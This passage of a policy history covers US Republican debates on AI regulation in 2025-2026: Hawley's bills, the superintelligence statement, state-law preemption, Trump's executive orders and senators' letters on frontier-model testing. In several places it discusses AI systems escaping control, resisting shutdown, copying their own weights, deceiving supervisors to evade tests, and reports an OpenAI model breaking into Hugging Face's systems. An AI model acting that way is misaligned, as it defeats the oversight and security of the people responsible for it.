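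The department could argue that the Act entitles it to ask about an unreleased model. A developer must hand over information on request whether or not it has released the model, and the definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to begin a training run. But the department would first need to know that the model existed, and the Act does not require the developer to disclose this. The developer could also reply that a half-trained model had not yet passed the threshold.

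Critics said the bill would burden developers and give officials too much power. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of maintaining America's lead in AI. It quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

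Reason also described the bill as requiring "testing and approval", but the text gives the department no power to refuse approval, so it could not openly veto a model that had complied. Ball's warning still has merit, because delay can have much the same effect as a veto. An Energy Secretary could keep asking for more data, or decide that a company had not participated properly, and the Act sets no deadline for the department to finish. An administration could use this to punish a developer it disliked. A time limit on the tests and a quick appeal to a court would address most of this objection without weakening the tests.

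The argument about competition is harder to settle. Giving officials documents and access costs far less than training the model did, so the main burden would be any delay. Foreign companies would face the same ban if they sold a covered model in the United States, but the government would find it much harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that posted its model's weights online. If such models were nearly as good as American ones, American developers could lose customers to them during long delays. A few weeks of testing would be easier to defend, though the Act does not guarantee that testing would be that short.

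Reason also thought Hawley was exaggerating the danger to jobs. He had written on X that Congress could not allow American jobs to take a back seat to AI. Even if the magazine was right, this would be a reason to remove labour markets from the list of adverse incidents, but it would have no bearing on whether the government should check a model for scheming.

The bill has some practical weaknesses that neither camp discussed much. It would not give the Energy Department any new money, although skilled red teams are expensive. It would also allow the department to collect the weights of the most advanced American models, which would give foreign spies another place to steal them from, but it sets no security standard for storing them.

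### What happened to the bill

S. 2938 went to the Senate's commerce committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the Senate effort for the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a co-sponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. Her support for federal tests of frontier models is notable because in June 2025 she briefly accepted a compromise that would have paused state laws on frontier AI safety for five years.

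Despite her influence, the bill did not get through the committee. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At the end of that month, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

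### Hawley's other AI bills of 2025

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists a bill Hawley introduced early in 2025 to separate American AI development from China's, bringing his total for the year to six AI bills. Only the Risk Evaluation Act would have the government test whether people can control a model. Another could affect the risk of losing control indirectly, by making developers pay when their systems behave in unintended ways.

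That bill is the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced with Hawley on the same day as the Risk Evaluation Act. It would treat AI systems as products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer that designed a system carelessly, failed to warn of its dangers or sold it in a defective condition. Covered harms include death, injury, financial loss and serious emotional distress.

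The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had planned what the system did. But someone suing over a defective design would usually have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, which would be difficult if the behaviour was new to everyone. The bill addresses one weakness of liability, that a bankrupt developer cannot pay, by letting the victim sue the company that used or operated the system. It would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed, which the National Law Review said might be unfair to defendants. The Judiciary Committee had taken no action on the bill by June 2026, according to *AI LEAD Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us.

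On 21 July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, Hawley's first response to the defeated moratorium. It would let people sue anyone who used their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent, including to train a generative AI system. According to the text in AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025), a successful claimant would receive at least $1,000, and possibly three times the company's profits from the data. If a million people each won the minimum, the company would owe $1 billion, as much as the minimum fines under the Risk Evaluation Act for 1,000 days of refusing to let the government test its model.

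Hawley's office promoted the data bill as a way for working Americans to sue Big Tech (*Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*), but the bill also applies to small companies. As of June 2026, it too was still in the Judiciary Committee, according to *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (wtfvote.us).

On 5 November Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. It would not stop companies from replacing workers. Hawley said experts projected that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to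 Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. A House version followed in April 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists the Senate bill as still in committee.

The GUARD Act has got furthest. Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025, with Blumenthal among its co-sponsors. It would ban companies from offering minors AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language was too broad, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported.

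The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 despite the objections, while parents of harmed children watched. The bill, whose full name is the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, has co-sponsors ranging from the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee to the Democrat Chris Murphy (U.S. Congress, 2026).

Hawley shared his colleagues' priorities. At a conference in March 2026, he said that "the first thing we need to do" was to stop AI chatbots from targeting children, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*. He doubted that Congress could agree on anything else if it could not agree on that. The GUARD Act reached the Senate's calendar on 11 May, making it eligible for a floor vote, but the Senate has not held one, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor.

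## October 2025 to March 2026: the superintelligence statement and the second preemption fight

On 22 October 2025, three weeks after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck joined scientists, clergy and former officials in signing a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence. This was a much more drastic demand than the Act's. Within a month, Trump and House Republican leaders were trying again to override state AI laws. The Republicans who resisted them mostly repeated that summer's arguments about children, censorship and states' rights.

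### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, had also published the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training that Hawley asked witnesses about, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people eventually signed, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

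The scientific consensus condition concerns loss of control. It is demanding because scientists would have to agree that developers will keep the system under control, not just that someone could. The public buy-in condition concerns consent, and it would still apply if every scientist were satisfied.

The prohibition would also apply at an earlier stage of development than the ban in Hawley's Act, which would stop a company from releasing an untested model but not from building one. It would cover any developer, whether a government laboratory or Google. But the sentence leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, in which countries, and how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in.

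Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had testified to Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to the institute's account of the launch (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description is fair in principle because the prohibition could end, but in practice the prohibition would work as a ban until scientists knew how to control such a system.

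The best-known conservatives on the list were Bannon and Beck. Two evangelical leaders also signed: Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's announcement named no Republican then in office.

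A poll that the institute released the same day found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the smaller figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because someone who wanted only a few rules for chatbots would also have rejected the status quo.

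### What the signatories said elsewhere

On *War Room* two weeks later, Bannon criticized AI developers rather than the technology. He mocked the industry's "boy geniuses" and said, "These people are out of control" (Media Matters, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*, 2025). But he called them incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech", which excludes the field most relevant to the superintelligence statement he had signed. This weakens his contempt as a reason to doubt that they would keep a superintelligence under control.

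Bannon came much closer to the text in an interview that December with Jon Stokes, a technology writer who runs an AI start-up. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time" and said, "We are summoning the demon." Stokes, who does not expect superintelligence, took the demon to be the same alien intelligence that atheist AI researchers fear. Bannon also said, "There are certain things you can unwind. You can't unwind this." Stricter definitions of loss of control include irreversibility, and an irreversible loss of control would be just as bad if the developer were small or public.

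In the same interview Bannon asked, "Who controls the country?" He said the choice was whether the "tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". He had made the same complaint about a few powerful men in July. But either group could run the deal only if the AI followed its instructions.

Stokes thought the populists made practical complaints about AI mainly to weaken the billionaires. His example was water. Bannon readily told reporters that data centres were draining the aquifers, although Stokes put their direct use at about 0.04 per cent of the country's fresh water in 2023. Stokes has a business interest in the matter, but if his figure is even roughly right, Bannon was choosing some of his arguments for their effect. Stokes also believed the populists' deeper aims were spiritual. Bannon told him that AI was man's attempt to do the work of the Holy Spirit, an objection that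 neither scientific consensus nor a favourable opinion poll would answer.

Beck was worried about superintelligence before the institute's statement. In July, The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) reported his alarm at Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI. "This is the last year that we have before things get really weird," he said. He was warning about what the system could do rather than attacking a company his listeners already disliked, since conservatives tended to regard Grok as the AI on their side and Anthropic's models as "woke". His warning fits the statement he signed better than most of Bannon's remarks do.

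The two evangelicals fit it even better. Moore wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Kim warned against building "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Both quotes come from the institute's own announcement, where signatories would be expected to keep to the subject.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of why a person signed. The institute's preface lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, and a person could sign out of concern about any one of them. Someone angry at Silicon Valley could sign because the statement called for public buy-in, and someone afraid of AI itself could sign because it called for scientific consensus. Signing was also easy, since nobody had to vote for a bill, fund an agency or explain what to do about China.

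Signing the superintelligence statement committed Bannon to a position that others could quote back at him. He could no longer consistently accept a superintelligence, even one built by patriots with the government's blessing, unless scientists agreed that it was controllable. That went further than the regulation he had called for in July.

### How the institute recruited conservatives

The institute's next project was a longer document with a wider coalition. Nguyen describes its origins in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Tegmark, a professor at MIT, did much of the recruiting. He invited Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, to a small trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans. He spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped draft the text but could not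 attend.

About 90 people attended a meeting in New Orleans, which the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates to 26–28 January. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, and organisers who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. None of them knew who else would be there until they arrived.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry, although Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed an earlier set of principles it drew up in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called the industry's absence "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests had come to dominate other conferences. Leaving the companies out also made it easier for populists to come, since they were unlikely to join a coalition with the men Bannon attacks on air.

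Some conservatives already wanted such allies. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, argued that the right should learn from labour unions' long experience of technological change. His institute endorsed the declaration, as did the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

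Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94 per cent of attendees, which would mean only five or six dissenters. He compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party. He warned the meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that a document could only inspire one.

### What the declaration commits its signers to

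The institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026. Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim, Allen and Toscano endorsed it, as did Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, another conservative think tank. The declaration's 33 principles come under five headings: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and company responsibility.

Several principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) address loss of control more precisely than anything Bannon or Beck had said on air. Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. Developers must not design systems that could control weapons of mass destruction, copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems would need review before development if there is doubt about whether they can be controlled. This review would close the gap MIRI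 had found in Hawley's Act, which restricted only release.

The declaration's rule is about how developers design a system, so it would not obviously cover one that learned to resist shutdown by accident, which is how misalignment usually arises. The declaration also repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, but it requires consensus only that it "can be done" safely, whereas the October statement required consensus that it "will be done" safely. If scientists agreed that a careful laboratory could build such a system safely but expected a hurried one to fail, the prohibition would be lifted under the new wording but not the old.

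Only seven of the principles fall under the heading of human control. Others forbid AI monopolies, legal personhood for AI, and chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment. They also protect religious practice and provide for criminal penalties against executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. A conservative could endorse the whole list mainly to protect the family. In the announcement, Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), Toscano did not mention superintelligence but accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

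A week later, *War Room* discussed AI in the American war with Iran, one sign that the interest in control went beyond signing. The summary of *Episode 5206* (Bannon's War Room, 2026) describes military decisions that once took hours or days and now take seconds, and raises the question of what human oversight means at that speed. This concern was about the Pentagon, so dislike of Big Tech does not explain it. It also differed somewhat from the fear of a system that resists correction, because commanders could still choose to slow down.

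### What each side gained

The researchers gained allies who were hard to dismiss as liberal "doomers". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the October signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Conservatives gained the support of Nobel laureates and Yoshua Bengio, and they benefited from an advertising campaign. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on it, starting in five states that included Iowa, Kentucky and North Carolina. Weingarten explained that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that unions, churches and some allies from the other party might do better together.

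The institute also took up causes that its new allies cared about. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This gave the institute, which is worried about human extinction, a working relationship with a prominent Republican governor, though the projects have no direct bearing on superintelligence.

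An obvious weakness of the alliance was the source of some of its money and staff. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces Humans First, where Allen was now a senior fellow, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, the funder associated with effective altruism. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that when the group held a public meeting in a New York church in March, David Sacks called it "a censorship power play". The money is a good reason to ask who chose the group's priorities, but it does not explain Allen's own views, which he had published in 2023.

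### Preemption in the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that might fail alone. In mid-November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to ban the enforcement of state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He argued that state overregulation threatened economic growth, that some states were forcing "Woke AI" on developers, and that China would otherwise catch up, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

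Within hours, DeSantis called the plan "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from dealing with political censorship, apps that prey on children, stolen intellectual property, and data centres' use of power and water. Although he said AI was the most significant economic and cultural change under way, all four harms he listed happen while companies remain in control of their products. State laws against those harms would not change the most capable models.

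Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had organised the Republican governors' letter in June, also opposed the provision. So did more than 290 state lawmakers, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, an announcement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Greene's objection now rested on federalism alone. The Washington Stand quotes her as saying that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state". In June she had also argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

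The second preemption fight was one of Marjorie Taylor Greene's last in the House. On 21 November 2025 she announced that she would resign, and left on 5 January 2026. She had fallen out with Trump over foreign policy and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so AI was at most a small part of the quarrel. Opponents of preemption lost a Republican who had been willing to vote against the president's main bill over the issue.

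Most Democrats also opposed the provision, and congressional leaders would not let it stop the defence bill from passing, as Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said supporters were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

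Hawley was pleased, writing on X, "This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT," according to a report reproduced by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). A week later he told Semafor, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though" (Everett, *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, 2025). Unlike Greene, who wanted Washington to leave the matter to the states, Hawley wanted Washington to act and had several bills ready. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who in the summer had called state control unworkable, agreed that Washington should act and blamed the states' activity on the slowness of Congress.

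### The executive order of December 2025

After failing twice in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, states that having 50 different regulatory regimes is especially hard on start-ups. It also states that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

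California's Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, can illustrate how the order was meant to work:

1. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to look in particular for laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, so a reporting law like California's was an obvious candidate.
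2. A new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, could ask a court to strike the law down.
3. California would lose access to part of its federal broadband money, namely what was left for purposes other than building networks.
4. Any agency that awards discretionary grants could consider making the state promise not to enforce the law while a grant lasted.
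5. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that displaced conflicting state rules.

Trump could not repeal California's law himself. The state could keep enforcing it until a court, Congress or an agency with the necessary authority intervened, and Trump could carry out his funding threats only as far as existing federal law allowed. Cruz had proposed the broadband condition in June, and the Senate had rejected it. This time it needed no vote, but it had a weaker legal basis than an act of Congress would have provided.

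The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of DeSantis's and Blackburn's complaints. They did not cover frontier AI safety, although the advisers could add other topics later, and they did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding threats.

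The patchwork argument has some force against rules like California's, because a developer might have to report the same incident to several states in different forms. The argument about ideological bias does not apply to these rules, because a duty to report that a model has escaped its operators' control does not require the model to give false answers.

### Republican states and the White House framework

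The White House also put pressure on individual Republican legislators. In February 2026 it told Utah lawmakers that it opposed a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans. The bill was by Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had criticised the first moratorium. Few people would suspect Utah of forcing progressive ideology on chatbots, so the White House evidently objected to a state regulating frontier AI at all.

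In Florida, DeSantis wanted an AI Bill of Rights that would, among other things, stop children from having accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's consent. The state senate passed it, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state house, refused to hold a vote. According to Spitfire News, a delegation from Humans First went to his office to demand one. Humans First was founded out of concern for AI's larger dangers, but this bill was about children and chatbots, the part of the agenda that Republicans found easiest to support.

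On 20 March the White House published the National Policy Framework that the December order had called for. It is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. Its central recommendation is that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Lawyers had worried about almost the same words in the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz the previous June, because any AI law places its burden on AI.

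According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary, the framework mentions frontier models as a source of "national security concerns". Its other subjects include scams, censorship, copyright and worker training. A model evading its developer's control could count as a national security concern, but so could a Chinese spy stealing its weights, and officials could satisfy the recommendation by addressing only the espionage.

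Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It broadly followed the president's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and it would repeal Section 230, according to Alston & Bird. She had led the Senate's revolt against the first moratorium, and her disagreements with the White House were still mostly about who could sue the companies and on what grounds.

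## April to July 2026: Trump allies ask for government approval of AI models

In the spring of 2026, the Republican argument over AI moved from who may write the rules to whether companies should be free to release their most capable models. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations and governments so that they could strengthen their defences. In May, Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies asked the president to require government approval of dangerous models, but Trump chose a voluntary scheme. In June, Hawley talked mostly about jobs, electricity and children.

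### The Humans First letter

Humans First began the year as a cross-party group but relaunched as a conservative one in April. On 15 May it sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, about three dozen from church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Besides Bannon, the signatories listed in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* are Amy Kremer, the group's chair; Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI; Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies; Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a right-wing campaign group; and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

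The signatories asked for an executive order requiring testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. They compared such models to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes their warning about systems that could help someone design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reports that they also mentioned elections and military defence.

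These are mostly dangers of misuse. None of the four outlets reports any warning in the letter about an AI system that people cannot stop. This is odd given who signed it. Bannon and Van Beek's institute had both backed a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be controlled. The organisers of the Humans First letter may have thought that Trump would respond more readily to warnings about terrorists and hackers. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed to the White House in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that reviewers also consider whether a model could replicate itself, acquire resources or carry out AI research autonomously.

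Anthropic's Mythos model made the request timely. Earlier in the year, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Gizmodo reports that after Mythos appeared, officials considered ending the dispute and signed agreements with more developers to review models before release. Mythos also illustrated the signatories' complaint that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority to deploy technologies" with such effects on national security. Anthropic alone had decided who could use Mythos, and a less cautious company could have sold a similar model to anyone.

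They also attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, so hostility to the companies was part of their case. But the government approval they asked for would apply to any developer of a dangerous model, popular or not. Bannon told Axios, "we must have mandatory testing and government approval." This was stricter than Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the government test models without giving it the power to reject them. It was also more concrete than the superintelligence ban Bannon had endorsed in 2025, which did not specify who would enforce it.

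Government approval of AI models would reduce the risk of losing control only if the testers checked for that risk. Tests could find that a model had no dangerous knowledge of biological weapons, and the model could still deceive its operators. But if a government already had the power to hold back a model, adding tests for deception later would be much easier than creating that power.

The signatories had reason to think Republican voters would support them. On 22 May, a week after the letter, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, Fortune (2026) reported. True support may be lower, because the institute campaigns for such testing and pollsters rarely mention the drawbacks of safety checks when asking about them. Axios reported that even White House officials who liked the idea of testing had backed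 away from requiring approval.

### Trump's voluntary order

The White House already had an executive order on frontier models almost ready when the letter arrived. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, although the draft ruled out compulsory licensing. The following week, the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony and then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

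Sacks's remark ignored the pastors and Trump loyalists who had just asked for something stricter than the draft. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
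2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

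The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. A developer can refuse to take part, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the testers find.

The tests would detect a risk of losing control only indirectly. A model would probably need to be good at hacking to escape from its developer's computers, so the NSA might well examine the same models that worried ARI. But testing whether a model can break into a network does not show whether it would do so against its operators' wishes. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its supervisors might never be reviewed.

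Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). He disputed that Trump had scaled it back, although the review period had shrunk by two-thirds. California Insider reported Steinhauser's objection that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". By contrast, Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the 2025 moratorium, argued that open-ended orders could give officials more control over AI, possibly including what models are allowed to say, Lennett reports.

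Events soon gave Thierer some support. About two weeks after the order, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The government was therefore holding back models from two leading developers while its formal policy remained voluntary. A law of the kind Humans First wanted would at least have had to specify who could block a model and on what grounds, which the companies had little certainty about in June.

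Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by calling for more regulation, including mandatory third-party testing and government power to block high-risk deployments, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). A year earlier, Bannon had named Amodei as one of four men who should not be left to drive AI, but both men now wanted the government to have roughly the same power. The risks Amodei listed included loss of control, self-improving AI, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

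### Jim Banks and AI that improves itself

Jim Banks of Indiana wrote more directly about loss of control that spring than any other Republican senator. On 13 May, two days before the Humans First letter, he wrote to Bessent and four other senior officials that Mythos was "only one example of a much broader challenge" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He said there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and that the leading companies themselves believed superintelligence could pose risks that science did not yet know how to address.

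Banks asked how the government could assess models for "loss of control to AI systems themselves" and for the ability to automate AI research. He asked whether companies should have to report a system that tried to copy its own weights out of their computers. He also asked what would happen if a company with a voluntary agreement stopped sharing information for financial or political reasons, a question that Trump's order three weeks later did not address.

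In a second letter that June, Banks supported the order but urged agencies to include in any voluntary testing whether AI could improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). This matters for control because each version of such a system could help design the next. If people stopped understanding or checking the changes, a fault in one version could pass to later ones, and the systems might become more capable faster than anyone could test them. In August, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Banks also asked for oversight of unreleased models.

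Banks wanted American companies to stay ahead of China and praised the administration for avoiding "extremely heavy-handed approaches", so dislike of the industry cannot explain these letters. He called AI that outperforms people at AI research potentially the most important threshold of all, and wrote that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Keeping control of AI could become much harder at that point, yet a country racing to get there first has a reason to cut short the tests he was asking for.

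He rejected an arms control treaty because he expected China to cheat. He proposed instead that the United States discuss with China only measures it would want to adopt anyway. This would avoid relying on Chinese honesty, but it would exclude measures worth taking only if both countries take them, such as a joint slowdown.

### Hawley's case in June

A few hours after Trump signed the order, Hawley addressed about 500 people, including administration officials, at the American Compass gala in Washington. He avoided criticising the president, but a Dispatch report excerpted by American Compass described the speech as an implicit indictment of Vice President Vance's position on AI and his ties to Silicon Valley investors. A week later, Hawley made much the same case in his op-ed for The Free Press.

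The op-ed begins with Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people, where residents filled a school gymnasium to ask how a proposed $6 billion data centre would affect electricity bills, land values and water. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent up for re-election. Hawley took this as evidence that ordinary people felt they were "being handed the bill" for Big Tech's plans.

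**Jobs.** He accepts that automation may create new kinds of work, but objects that people who lose their jobs cannot easily move to where the new ones appear. He expects them to suffer losses that the winners do not share. He thinks a universal basic income would not help, because work gives people a calling and a place in their community as well as wages. *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a longer version of the speech in the religious journal First Things, describes a K-shaped economy in which developers and investors rise while truck drivers, paralegals and new graduates decline.

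The argument about transition costs is reasonable, but his remedy is vague. He wants the government to understand what is happening in the job market and commit resources to helping workers adapt, but he doesn't say how much to commit or to whom. The argument about transition costs also doesn't depend on AI escaping control.

Hawley wants the law to require data centre owners to supply their own power, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water. This is his most practical proposal, since engineers can measure what a data centre uses and regulators can charge the company for it. However, the same rule would make sense for an aluminium smelter, and it would not change the AI models that run in the data centre.

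By **safety**, he means the safety of children. He writes that AI's "most dangerous frontier" is a child's bedroom, rather than boardrooms or battlefields. He cites the case of Adam Raine as evidence and urges the Senate to vote on the GUARD Act. He does not mention the Risk Evaluation Act, although his office listed it in the introduction to the op-ed.

Hawley sees a question of self-government behind all of these. He accuses Big Tech of wanting a "technocratic oligarchy" and argues that "a country governed by experts is not a republic." When he writes that AI will control us if we do not control it, he is mostly talking about who makes the rules. He came closer to a fear of AI itself when he told the gala, according to his Senate office, "Left to itself, artificial intelligence will not choose moral liberty." But he then predicted that it would gather power "into the fewest hands the world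 has ever seen". He was referring to power held by people, so loss of control in the technical sense is barely a concern in either text.

In Morning Answer Chicago's *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, the free-market critic Jessica Melugin compared Hawley to the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the independent Bernie Sanders, and argued that politicians overrate their ability to foresee risks and direct technology. Her argument works better against federal licensing than against the op-ed, which asks for fairly ordinary things. The government can make data centres pay for their electricity, for example, without predicting the future of AI.

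### Strategy and ambition

Hawley had explained some of these choices in January 2026, when he told Axios that Republicans should rally around two populist issues, keeping electricity rates down and protecting children from chatbots. He said many voters already thought their bills were too high, and the prospect of a Silicon Valley company raising them further was "not speculative". Loss of control was a much harder subject for a politician who wanted to focus on harms that voters could already see. He also complained about chatbots challenging people's religious beliefs, calling this "crazy stuff".

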